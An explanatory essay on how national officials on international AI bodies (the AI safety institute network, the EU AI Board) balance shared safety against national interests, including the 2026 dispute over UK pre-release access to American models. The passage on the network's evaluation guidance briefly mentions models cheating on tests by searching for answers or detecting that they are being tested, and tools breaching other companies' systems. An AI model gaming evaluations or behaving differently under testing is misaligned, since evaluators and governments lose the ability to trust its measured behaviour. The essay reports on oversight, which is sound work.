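# Do national officials on international AI bodies serve shared safety or national interests?

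## What national officials on international bodies are there to do

Governments use international bodies to deal with matters that cross borders, such as shipping safety, nuclear materials and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Most of these bodies have a council of officials from the member states, which makes the decisions, and a permanent staff, the secretariat, which prepares the meetings, the papers and often the proposals. Bodies that deal with AI resemble the council more than the secretariat. National officials fill the seats in the network of government AI institutes, on the European Union's AI Board and at the AI summits.

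All countries would benefit from some safety measures, whoever bears the cost (their shared safety interest). Each government also has a national agenda, such as protecting its companies, its security or its influence. Which of the two an official serves depends a good deal on who can reward that official, and people on international bodies differ in this. The usual arrangements, which vary somewhat from body to body, look like this:

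| Position | Who appoints | Who pays | Who instructs | Who decides the next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed delegate | Own government | Own government | Own government | Own government |
| Member in a personal capacity | A government, a vote of member states, or the head of the organisation | Usually the home employer | Formally, nobody | Home employer; the appointing body for a second term |
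| Seconded official | The organisation, from people a government offers | Government or organisation, by agreement | The organisation | Own government |
| Independent staff member | Head of the organisation | The organisation | Head of the organisation | The organisation |

An instructed delegate votes as their government directs. The vote need not be selfish, since a government may want a strict safety rule and send its delegate to fight for one. A delegate who thinks an instruction is mistaken can also argue with the ministry before the meeting. But delegates advance their careers by delivering the government's position without surprises, and nobody rewards them for voting against instructions, even when good evidence led them to do so.

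Members who serve in a personal capacity, as is common on scientific panels, have a formal duty to use their own judgement and take no instructions. University professors are rewarded mainly with standing among other specialists, which encourages them to make defensible judgements. The same formal status does much less to make serving ministry officials independent, because they still report to their superiors at the ministry.

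In a secondment, a government lends an employee to an international body, and the employee usually returns afterwards. Secondees take orders from the international body, but their government decides their next promotion, so the safe course for them is to do the job competently and avoid offending it.

The founders of the United Nations tried to make its staff entirely independent of their home countries. Under Article 100 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General and the staff "shall not seek or receive instructions from any government". In the article's second paragraph, every member state undertakes "not to seek to influence them in the discharge of their responsibilities".

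In *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, a lecture he gave while UN Secretary-General, Hammarskjöld (1961) recalled that the first plan for the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had nine national secretaries taking turns to serve the League's Council, each with a staff from his own country. International bureaux before the First World War had worked in much the same way, with officials on loan from governments. Eric Drummond, the League's first Secretary-General, instead built a staff that owed its duties to the League alone. The behaviour of German and Italian Fascists then showed how national pressure could weaken that loyalty, and in Hammarskjöld's account this is why the UN Charter puts a duty on governments as well as on staff. During the UN's creation, one government proposed that a candidate's home state should have to consent to the appointment. A large majority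 refused, because a right of consent would have given governments an indirect way to put pressure on the Secretary-General.

Later rules are more specific and suggest where their drafters expect trouble. The United Nations' *Standards of conduct for the international civil service* extend the ban on instructions to cover officials on secondment. They also bar staff from lobbying delegations for promotion, and they call on governments to stay out of recruitment and careers and not to put undue pressure on staff who are seeking a government job. Staff may give a delegate facts or help to draft a resolution, but they need approval from the head of the organisation before they write a government's speeches or arguments. The General Assembly approved the current version with effect from 1 January 2026, according to *Resolution from the UNGA on the Common System*, a summary by FICSA, a federation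 of staff associations. The rules probably respond to things that have happened, though they do not show how often.

The separation from governments also does not extend to the United Nations Secretary-General, who appoints the rest of the Secretariat's staff. Under *Chapter XV*, the part of the UN Charter on the Secretariat, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council. The Secretary-General therefore owes the post to governments, above all to the five that hold a veto in the Council.

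Whether anyone can really be neutral in such a job is an old dispute. Hammarskjöld was answering a remark that the journalist Walter Lippmann had reported from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, that there are neutral countries but "no neutral men". He granted at a press conference soon afterwards that this might be true of people, who have convictions if they are worth anything, and held that a person of integrity can still act neutrally. He was not a disinterested witness, since the Soviet Union was then attacking him for bias over the Congo. His lecture does contain one observation that matters for AI. The League's staff had an easier time staying neutral because it was only to collate documents and prepare the ground for decisions, without suggesting what they should be. The Charter allowed member states to hand the Secretary-General political tasks, and neutrality then became a harder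 problem. A staff that must declare a company's model unsafe has a task of the harder kind. (How neutral international staff are in practice is a matter of evidence, which comes under "When a permanent international staff changes the outcome".)

### Why governments delegate, and how they keep control

Political scientists study these arrangements with principal-agent theory, borrowed from economics, in which a principal grants an agent conditional authority to act on its behalf. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) applies the theory to international organisations, with member governments as principals and the organisation and its staff as agent. It defines a principal as an actor that can both grant authority and revoke it. By that definition, a delegate's principal is a single government, which can recall the delegate at any time. A secretariat's principal is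 the membership acting together. Much of the case for independent staff rests on this difference, because one unhappy member usually cannot revoke a secretariat's authority alone.

Governments give up this control in return for benefits that Bradley and Kelley (2008) list in *The Concept of International Delegation*, drawing partly on Hawkins and colleagues. A body that does the same task repeatedly builds up expertise that no single state could match, as the World Health Organization does with outbreaks. It can also settle disputes and fill in the details of an agreement so that governments need not renegotiate each time. When every party has a reason to evade a rule, an outside monitor makes their promises believable by giving each some assurance that the others are complying. This last benefit looks like the most important one for AI safety, because a government that wants a check on other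 countries' developers will probably have to accept a check on its own.

Delegation can lead to what the theory calls agency slack, meaning independent action by the agent that the principal does not want. Hawkins and colleagues divide it into shirking, where the agent does too little, and slippage, where the agent moves policy towards its own preferences. Principals respond by screening candidates before appointment, monitoring their work and punishing what they dislike. The agent's autonomy is the scope for independent action that remains under these controls, and it can be small even where the agent's formal powers are wide. Hawkins and colleagues observe that UN weapons inspectors in Iraq could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but had little autonomy because the United States and other Security Council members kept pressing for specific results.

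Bradley and Kelley add other ways for states to control an international organisation: a precise mandate, reporting duties, voting rules, funding and the right to leave. They also point out that an organisation can be more independent of some members than of others. The United States has much stronger controls over the World Bank than many other members do. In the 1990s it withheld its UN dues until the organisation reformed, a threat that would have little effect coming from most countries.

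Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022), in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, compared sixteen UN institutions to see which features go with slack. Slack went with staffing rules that favour the staff over the member governments, combined with either wide access for outside parties or both extensive authority and a vague mandate. This suggests that the terms of employment matter at least as much as the formal powers. But the researchers inferred slack indirectly, from the governments' reactions: a new evaluator, a new monitoring committee, a budget cut or a staff cut. They acknowledge that budgets also fall for other reasons. One of their examples is the American decision to withhold money from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, after it admitted Palestine in 2011. They count this as slippage by the secretariat, but the members' own representatives voted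 to admit Palestine, so it seems at least as much a case of a powerful state losing a vote.

*Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) distinguishes delegation, where states grant authority to an independent body such as a secretariat, from pooling, where they decide jointly and give up the national veto. Delegation means that staff may pursue their own aims, while pooling carries the separate risk of being outvoted. Across 72 organisations in 2010, the two had almost no correlation (0.02). The International Maritime Organization, which sets shipping rules, decides by simple majority and has about 300 staff who mostly provide secretarial support. In the Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, the secretariat drafts most of the legislation and can take members to court, but every government keeps its veto. So knowing that an AI body votes by majority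 would tell us little about how strong its staff are, and in particular about who has agenda-setting power, the right to decide which questions and drafts the council votes on.

Researchers disagree about when states delegate. Hawkins and colleagues expect less delegation as governments' preferences diverge, and also where voting rules do not match the real distribution of power. Koremenos studied a large set of agreements in the UN's treaty collection and found that almost half involved some kind of delegation, and that delegation to outside bodies rose with the number of parties and the differences between them. The two views may be compatible, because her data include only agreements that states concluded, often with a court or tribunal to settle disputes, and not negotiations that broke down because the parties were too far apart.

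### Three states and a safety finding

A small example shows why the same government might welcome a neutral organ in one situation and refuse it in another. States A, B and C vote on safety findings, each of which would oblige a developer to withdraw a model. Each adopted finding is worth 30 to every state in reduced risk but costs the developer's home state 50 in lost business.

| Findings adopted | A | B | C | Total |
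|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, against a developer in A | −20 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Three, one against each state | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| Three, all against developers in A | −60 | 90 | 90 | 120 |

With a single finding, country A gains 30 but gives up 50, a net loss of 20, while the three countries together gain 40. If A has a veto, its delegate will use it.

Now suppose there are three findings, one against a developer in each state. If every state has a veto, each government blocks the finding against its own developer, and no state gains anything. If all three findings pass, each state loses 20 from the finding against its own developer and gains a total of 60 from the other two. Each state is then 40 ahead, so all three governments have a reason to hand the decision to a neutral organ beforehand.

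Majority voting would also pass these findings, because two states gain from each. But it would pass them even if the total losses exceeded the gains. If A had lost 100 from the first finding, the three states together would have lost 10, and B and C would still have voted for it. A neutral body that counted every state's gains and losses would adopt the finding if A lost 50 and reject it if A lost 100.

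In the last row the total is still 120, but all three findings fall on A. A loses 60 while the others gain 90 each, so A refuses to delegate. If a share *s* of all findings falls on A, its average result per finding is 30 − 50*s*, which is positive when *s* is below 0.6. A state will therefore accept a neutral organ if it expects to be the target of fewer than six findings in ten.

Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are concentrated in very few countries, chiefly the United States and China. These countries' position is closer to the last row than to the one above it. On these invented numbers, two host states that split the findings evenly would each still gain 5 per finding. A host that expected two thirds of the findings to concern its own developers would stay out. Countries without a frontier developer gain 30 from every finding,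 so they lose nothing by supporting strict oversight.

Bradley and Kelley describe the same unevenness in nuclear control. How much a state gives up by accepting a rule depends on what it would have done without the rule. The Dominican Republic and Iran can accept identical restrictions under the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the Dominican Republic gives up nothing it could or would have built.

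The example is heavily simplified. It gives every state the same benefit, although a country might fear an accident more when the developer is on its own soil. It assumes that the findings are correct, that everyone knows the costs in advance and that governments comply. It treats each state as one actor, although a country's citizens may gain from a finding that hurts its largest company. It also rules out compensation. In the last row, B and C could each pay A 35, which would leave A 10 ahead and B and C with 55 each. Real bargaining often includes such payments, in money or in concessions on other issues, and they could persuade a host state that would otherwise refuse.

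### Telling the motive from the vote

B's delegate may vote for the finding against A because it would reduce risk or because B's own companies compete with the developer in A, and the vote does not show which. A may likewise vote against the finding to shield its company or because it honestly thinks the evidence is poor. A ministry that wants to shield a company will talk about the evidence anyway, so public explanations of votes do not settle much. Patterns across many decisions are more informative, and four kinds of comparison seem worth making.

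One way to tell whether officials serve shared safety or national interests is to compare their votes on cases involving their own state with their votes on similar cases elsewhere. If a delegate is strict with other states but lenient with their own, the simplest explanation is that they are serving national interests. However, they may also know facts about the home case that other officials lack. The comparison needs to cover several countries, each judged on similar facts, to make that explanation implausible.

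Where the secretariat prepares a written assessment before the council meets, a second test is to compare the council's decision with it. Councils are entitled to depart from the assessment, and staff make mistakes, so departures look like ordinary disagreement unless they regularly favour a member's own companies or allies. The test can also mislead because staff who know what the council will accept may soften the draft in advance, and the record will then show complete agreement.

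Elections make a useful natural experiment. If a country's vote changes soon after a new government takes office, while the facts before the council stay the same, the delegate was probably following instructions. The new government may sincerely hold a different view of what the shared interest requires, so the change is better evidence of instruction than of selfishness. An unchanged vote is weaker evidence still, because a national position can outlast a change of government. Heldt and colleagues note that several American administrations blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes.

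The best evidence of officials' motives comes from cases where the shared interest and the national interest are known to conflict. A judgement on an official's own state does not always involve such a conflict. If a finding against A brought A a benefit of 30 and a loss of 10, A would be 20 better off, and its officials could vote for the finding from either motive. If the loss were 50, a vote in favour would be evidence that they put the common interest first, unless they were trading the vote for a favour on another question. The conflict can also arise when another country is being judged. For example, B's officials may hold test results showing that a model from A is safe, when a finding against it would help B's companies. Such cases are scarce in any record because the national loss and the common benefit must both be reasonably clear before the vote, and governments that foresee the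 conflict often keep the question off the agenda.

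## The network of national AI institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes links government bodies that test advanced AI models or study how to test them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of countries agreed to create it, and it first met in San Francisco that November. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which has its own frontier developers, is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

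The network seems a likely place to find officials who serve shared safety. Its members are on fairly friendly terms, its subject is technical, and Adan, Guest and Araujo expected scientists rather than diplomats to make up most of the first meeting (*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). But these scientists work for national institutes, and ministers designate the institutes and decide what they work on.

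### Who does the network's work

Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, Adan and colleagues described the network as a gathering of separate bodies rather than a single organisation. It had no secretariat and no written procedure for admitting members or making decisions. The British and American institutes organised meetings and circulated information, with help from the US State and Commerce departments, and national governments paid for all of this work.

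The three researchers proposed a small secretariat of people from the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, with a few rotating places for other members. They also mentioned basing it in a single institute, rotating it as the G7 does, or housing it in an international organisation such as the UN. Only the last option would have come close to making the secretariat independent, because under the others the staff would still have answered to their own governments.

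The arrangement since then looks most like the one based in a single institute. Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the US institute under President Biden, held the chair until she resigned after Donald Trump took office. According to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*, the post was vacant until July 2025, when the members elected the director of the British institute for a term starting in November. By early December the British institute had an interim director, Adam Beaumont. The British government's press release that month, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, called the UK the Network Coordinator and did not mention a chair, so the role seems to belong to the country more than to any one person.

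The network's announcements of December 2025, February 2026 and July 2026 mention no staff employed by the network itself, so it probably still has none. British civil servants do the central work, which gives the UK some agenda-setting power. In *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute undertook to lead the work of turning the members' discussions into detailed guidance.

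### What the members have agreed

Some of the members test models together. THE AI reported that in July 2025 Kim Myung-joo, the director of South Korea's institute, credited Britain with leading the joint tests. Korea was then working with Britain and Singapore on defences against deepfakes, multilingual testing of language models, and the security of systems in which several AI agents interact. One aim was for models to give reliable results whatever the user's language and culture. Having several members helps a lot with this work, because a safeguard that holds in English may fail in Korean and few institutes could check many languages alone. Korea also had its own reason to take part, since its institute was building tools to test Korean AI products.

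In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement on how to evaluate models, and the AI Security Institute summarised them. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, and publish enough of their method for others to repeat the test. They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts of the model's actions, and report each evaluation separately. They should state how uncertain the results are and write the main findings so that policymakers can understand them. A test should estimate performance realistically, which can mean either drawing out the best a model can do or imitating ordinary use. Evaluators should also consider different languages and cultures.

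The members did not settle how evaluators with little money should set priorities, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it. They also left open how much to publish, given that a detailed method can help someone else reproduce a dangerous capability, and whether an evaluation should rest on a risk model, meaning a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real-world harm. Without a risk model, an evaluation may show how capable an AI model is but not how dangerous it is. Governments that disagree about regulation will probably find it easier to agree on how to measure capability.

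The network released its first guidance document at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. *Best Practice: Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for third-party evaluators, on whom businesses and governments rely. It covers existing tests that a computer can grade. It says that evaluators who adjust prompts to bring out a model's ability should do so on one set of questions and report results from another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final test, with a few more kept apart for early exploration. Where a language model does the grading, people should check a sample of its grades. Evaluators should also look for signs that the model has cheated, for instance by searching for the answers online, or has detected that it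 is being tested.

The guidance does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also does not address what results mean. These omissions include much of what alarmed governments in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their tools had breached other companies' systems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). They may simply reflect the order of work, since the drafters expected new evaluators to begin with automated tests and pointed readers to fuller guidance on agents elsewhere. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France have each written a paper on one of the open questions, and the network will turn to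 agents next.

All ten members gain from this work. A French test result is more useful in Canada if both countries measure in the same way, and a small institute can use the guidance instead of developing its own. Members also give up little by agreeing to the guidance, which is voluntary, includes no assessment of any company's model and sets no limit on acceptable risk. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about motives, because officials who cared only about their own country would have agreed too.

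Adan and colleagues had suggested a harder task: agreeing on what companies should include in their safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they promise to take against severe risks. Such an agreement could have put pressure on particular developers. The February points and the July guidance cover measurement and do not address the content of these frameworks.

Countries may also have a milder national interest in seeing their own methods become the common ones, because companies and evaluators that already use them have less to change. The July guidance builds mainly on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US standards agency, NIST. NIST pointed out in its announcement of the February agreement, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), that the consensus reflected much of the American institute's work. But the guidance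 also recommends British and Singaporean testing software and refers to the EU's code of practice. It may rely mainly on the American draft simply because that draft was the most complete.

### New names and new instructions

According to THE AI, the United States and Britain both proposed removing "Safety" from the network's name at the July 2025 meeting. The Americans wanted "Standards" and the British wanted "Security", to match the new names of their own institutes, while Japan, Singapore and South Korea wanted to keep the old name. The same article misdates that year's Paris summit by about three months, so its account of who wanted what needs some caution. The network did drop "Safety" in December, but it adopted neither proposed replacement. The British government attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

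Ministers had already changed the names of the two national institutes. In February 2025, Kyle renamed the British AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He argued that the new name would match what most people expected of such an institute, and added that the institute was not looking into freedom of speech.

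In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within NIST. He told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that he presented the new name as a move away from regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI has no permanent legal standing, and one of its directors, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, held the job for only four days.

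In February 2026, the British and American institutes announced the same eight points in different terms. The British institute wrote about trust and confident adoption. NIST wrote that CAISI took part in the network to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would "advocate for U.S. interests". NIST also credited CAISI with founding the network in November 2024, about seven months before CAISI took that name.

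NIST's wording is good evidence of American officials' instructions, but much weaker evidence that those instructions changed the technical work. In the same sentence, NIST promised to argue for "gold-standard measurement science", and a sound testing method can help both American companies and everyone else. Nothing in the eight points is particularly American, and none of them deals with authoritarian governments. The list might have looked much the same if the Biden administration's institute had signed it.

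The change of US government in January 2025 makes it possible to apply one of the four tests described under "What national officials on international bodies are there to do". Within about five months, the US institute had lost its director and received a new name and new instructions. Lutnick gave those instructions in public, so there is no need to infer that officials were following their government.

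Joint work with Britain continued, however. The AI Security Institute records that the two institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published the results in November 2024, the day before the network first met. After the change of name, they worked together on security flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and NIST reported that both companies had made improvements as a result. The Americans also stayed in the network and hosted its December 2025 meeting. The July guidance refers readers to a joint paper by CAISI and the British institute on how to analyse test logs.

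The American institute also kept its access to models. OpenAI and Anthropic later renegotiated the testing agreements they had signed with it in August 2024 to fit CAISI's instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before release. So the new government quickly changed the institute's purposes and public language, but day-to-day testing changed much less.

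Britain's institute kept its name when the government changed in July 2024. The new government's ministers renamed it seven months later, a few weeks after Trump's inauguration. Kyle did not give Washington as a reason, but the timing suggests that British ministers were partly adjusting to the new US administration.

### The dispute over access to American models

An institute can test a model before release only if the developer gives it access. The British institute has about 100 staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how it reports the problems it finds to developers, who try to fix them. Any fixes benefit users in every country. But the companies take part voluntarily, and most of the leading ones are American.

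Access to American models became less secure during 2026. In June the United States temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which shut out foreign users. That month a British minister told the House of Lords that the British institute had received both models before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the institute had never before missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

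The institute confirmed that it did not have Mythos 5.1. It told a parliamentary committee in a September letter, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, that Anthropic had given the model to no organisation outside the United States. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, also wrote in the letter that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. At that point, Mythos 5.1 was the only model the institute was known to be missing.

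On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. Politico relied on two unnamed sources, a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which had been preparing a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. An unnamed British official confirmed Politico's story to Bloomberg the next day, in a report carried by Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply. The request is therefore well reported, but no named American official has acknowledged it.

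The senior official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, according to a Politico report relayed in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). This is a serious argument, because the first users of a model that is good at finding software flaws have time to repair their systems before attackers have something similar. But it is an argument for protecting American systems first, and British systems presumably have many of the same flaws. Delaying British tests would make American systems safer mainly if the Americans feared a leak.

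The official also gave a plainer reason, "Because they're American companies", and said the request was existing policy for every new frontier model. The British institute had tested Mythos, Fable and Astra before their release, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested or it allowed British tests once the Americans had finished theirs.

Britain did not complain in public. Officials played down the effect and stressed how closely they worked with the United States. They had a national interest in access as well as the shared one, because Prime Minister Andy Burnham was trying to establish Britain as an honest broker on AI between other countries. He had met Trump at the United Nations two days before Politico's report, and used the trip to promote a leading role for the institute in AI safety. Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

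On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its request. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* carried the news without comment from the American government or either company. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) summarises the *Telegraph* as reporting that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied for the change. Narayan put part of this on the record in a speech the next day. He said that Britain had worked with the US government and the AI companies "to retain access" for the institute, both at the UN and at a gathering of developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland.

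Narayan confirmed less than the headlines suggested. British ministers have never acknowledged that the institute lost access beyond Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The only model he named as under test was Gemini 4 Argon from Google, which was not part of the reported request. He did not list the others, so it is unclear whether the institute now has Mythos 5.1. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he replied that countries that rely on someone else's technology have to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit. He was still very confident that the institute could test the latest models.

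### What the scientists can decide for themselves

One view of the network is that its technical staff will cooperate whatever ministers say. The joint work after January 2025 supports this view, as does the British institute's practice of publishing its methods through Inspect, its open-source testing software, which CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes. An institute in Kenya can use Inspect without a treaty or a minister's permission, and scientists in different countries can keep improving one another's tests when their governments are on poor terms.

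The other view is that ministers decide what the scientists may cooperate on, and the access dispute supports it. The reported request came from a White House office rather than from CAISI, the British institute's usual partner. Politicians and company executives then settled the matter. In the public accounts, neither CAISI nor the network had any part in it.

Both views are partly right. The scientists can choose their methods fairly freely, since no government has much reason to fight about them. Ministers control which models a foreign institute receives, and they used that control when the White House thought American security was at stake. Access to models probably matters more for safety, because the British institute would not have learned what Mythos 5.1 could do from good testing guidance alone.

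In 2024, Adan and colleagues advised against sharing unreleased models across the whole network, because the information was too sensitive and companies would want to choose who received it. They thought companies gave models to the American and British governments largely because they operated in those countries and could be pressured there, while the network had no comparable leverage. The events of September suggest that Britain has much less leverage than America. In July 2026, the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* had cited the June export controls as an example of how quickly a decision taken abroad can cut off British access.

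British ministers have also looked for other partners. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, wanted to work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Working with them could spread the institute's methods and share the cost of testing, but none of those governments can order an American company to hand over a model.

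A permanent staff employed by the network could have kept the chair's work going in the first half of 2025, when a change of government in one country left the post empty for months. It could also have kept its own record of which institutes had tested which models, so the public did not have to rely on unnamed officials. But it would not have obtained access to Mythos 5.1 unless the United States had promised it beforehand, and the network's members have made no such promises to one another.

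## The EU's AI Board and AI Office

Britain's AI Security Institute can test an American model only if the company agrees, but the European Commission, the European Union's executive, can demand access under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. It can require the developer of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks, to hand over documents or open the model to testing, and it can fine a developer that refuses. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples of general-purpose models.

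The Act also created the European AI Board, a council of national officials, but gave it very little say over particular companies. Governments agreed in advance to leave decisions about those companies to the Commission.

### What the Board does

Each of the 27 governments designates one representative to the Board for a three-year term, renewable once. *Article 65*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires representatives to have relevant powers in their own country, so most are probably serving officials. The European Artificial Intelligence Board's (2024) rules of procedure give each state one vote, which its representative casts "on behalf of" the state. Members therefore look much more like instructed delegates than people serving in a personal capacity.

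The same rules describe the Board as "an independent advisory group" and require it to protect its objectivity. Outside experts invited by the Board must declare any interest that could compromise their independence, but representatives of public authorities are exempt. An official whose ministry promotes a developer would therefore not have to declare that interest, though a professor would have to disclose a consulting contract with the same developer.

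The AI Office, part of the Commission, serves as the Board's secretariat. It attends without a vote, but it drafts the agenda in consultation with the chair, circulates the papers, writes the minutes and chairs the sub-groups. In a written vote, a government that does not reply in time counts as agreeing. Members also have some control over the agenda, since three states together can ask for an item, which the Office "should" then add, and the Board can change the agenda when it meets. One of the members chairs the Board, which decides by simple majority if it cannot reach consensus. The Office still has considerable power over the agenda, but Marcelin reports that the Board's tasks are limited to advice and coordination.

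National officials have more direct power outside the Board. National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on AI systems, such as a program that sorts job applications, which the Act treats separately from general-purpose models. Governments had to name these authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025. In March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only 8 of the 27 member states, according to Marcelin. The delay may reflect slow administration more than resistance, but it suggests that many governments did not treat the work as urgent.

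### One suspected risk, step by step

Suppose a new model turns out to be good at breaking into the control systems of power stations. The AI Act's scientific panel, for which the European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts, could start the case by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert". The panel can do this if it has reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level. Under the voting rule in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 of the 60, and no government has to agree.

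The Commission then decides whether to pursue the matter. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 90*, it must inform the Board before using its powers, but it doesn't need permission from national officials. If it acts, the panel supplies a rapporteur and two other members to advise it, according to Springlex (2025). A national authority can ask the Commission to open a case but cannot force it to, because *Article 88*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, gives the Commission "exclusive powers" over general-purpose models.

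The Commission would probably start with a request for information. If the answers were insufficient, or if the Commission wanted to investigate the risk further, the AI Office could evaluate the model itself or the Commission could appoint outside experts to do it. *Article 92* of the AI Act lets the Commission request access to the model through technical interfaces, and even to its source code. Evaluation is the only step in a case for which the Office must consult the Board first.

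The article sets no deadline for the Board's advice and does not oblige the Office to follow it. Under the Board's rules, a written vote takes at least five working days. A majority of members can end the written procedure and insist on a meeting, which usually requires ten days' notice if held online or thirty if held in person. Reluctant governments could therefore probably delay an evaluation by some weeks, but they could not stop it. The consultation would also warn them that an evaluation was coming, giving any government that wanted to protect the developer time to lobby the Commission.

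If the evaluation raised serious concern, the Commission could ask the developer to reduce the risk. It could also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, under the European Commission's *Article 93*. The developer might instead offer its own precautions, which the Commission can make binding. A developer that refuses a measure can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

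| Step | Who decides | What national officials can do |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | Majority of the scientific panel | Nothing formal |
| Request for information after an alert | Commission | The Board is informed |
| Evaluation of the model | AI Office | The Board advises first, which may cause delay |
| Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall after an alert | Commission | The Board is informed |
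| Fine | Commission | No vote |
| General rules on how evaluations work | Commission | A committee votes and can block |

Governments' real veto is in the last row, although it does not concern any one company. The Commission must use the "examination procedure" to set detailed rules for evaluations. A committee of national officials votes on the Commission's draft, and a large enough majority can block it. Governments that disliked evaluations in general could use this vote to make the rules narrow or slow.

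French officials on the Board could not block a fine on a French developer by voting against it. In EU banking supervision, by contrast, national supervisors vote on whether one of them broke the law (see "The European Banking Authority and the Danske Bank vote"). Governments have much more influence over what the law requires, and three of them used that influence in 2023.

### The 2023 paper against binding rules

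In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed binding duties for developers of foundation models, roughly what the AI Act now calls general-purpose AI models. Governments negotiate EU laws in the Council of the EU, and on 9 November national officials in one of its working groups objected to any regulation of these models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) described this as a sudden U-turn by Germany, France and Italy under pressure from national AI companies.

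Italy, France and Germany then set out their position in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risk lies in the uses of AI rather than in the technology, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models. Each developer would have to publish a model card describing the model's abilities, limits and safety test results, and a governance body could check the cards. There would be no penalties at first, and they could follow only if developers repeatedly broke their codes of conduct without correcting the problem. The governments also opposed a "two-tier approach", in which some foundation models would face stricter rules than others.

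Their argument has some force, because the same language model can summarise letters or choose between job applicants, and the second use needs more control. The argument is much weaker for a model that can help anyone plan a cyberattack, because the danger does not depend on a company building a particular product around it.

The paper also stated a national, or at least European, aim, which was for the rules to help "European players" emerge in the global race. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, pointed to two of them. Germany's government was championing Aleph Alpha, a developer funded partly by the German companies SAP and Bosch. Cédric O, a former digital minister and an ally of President Emmanuel Macron, was leading lobbying for the French developer Mistral.

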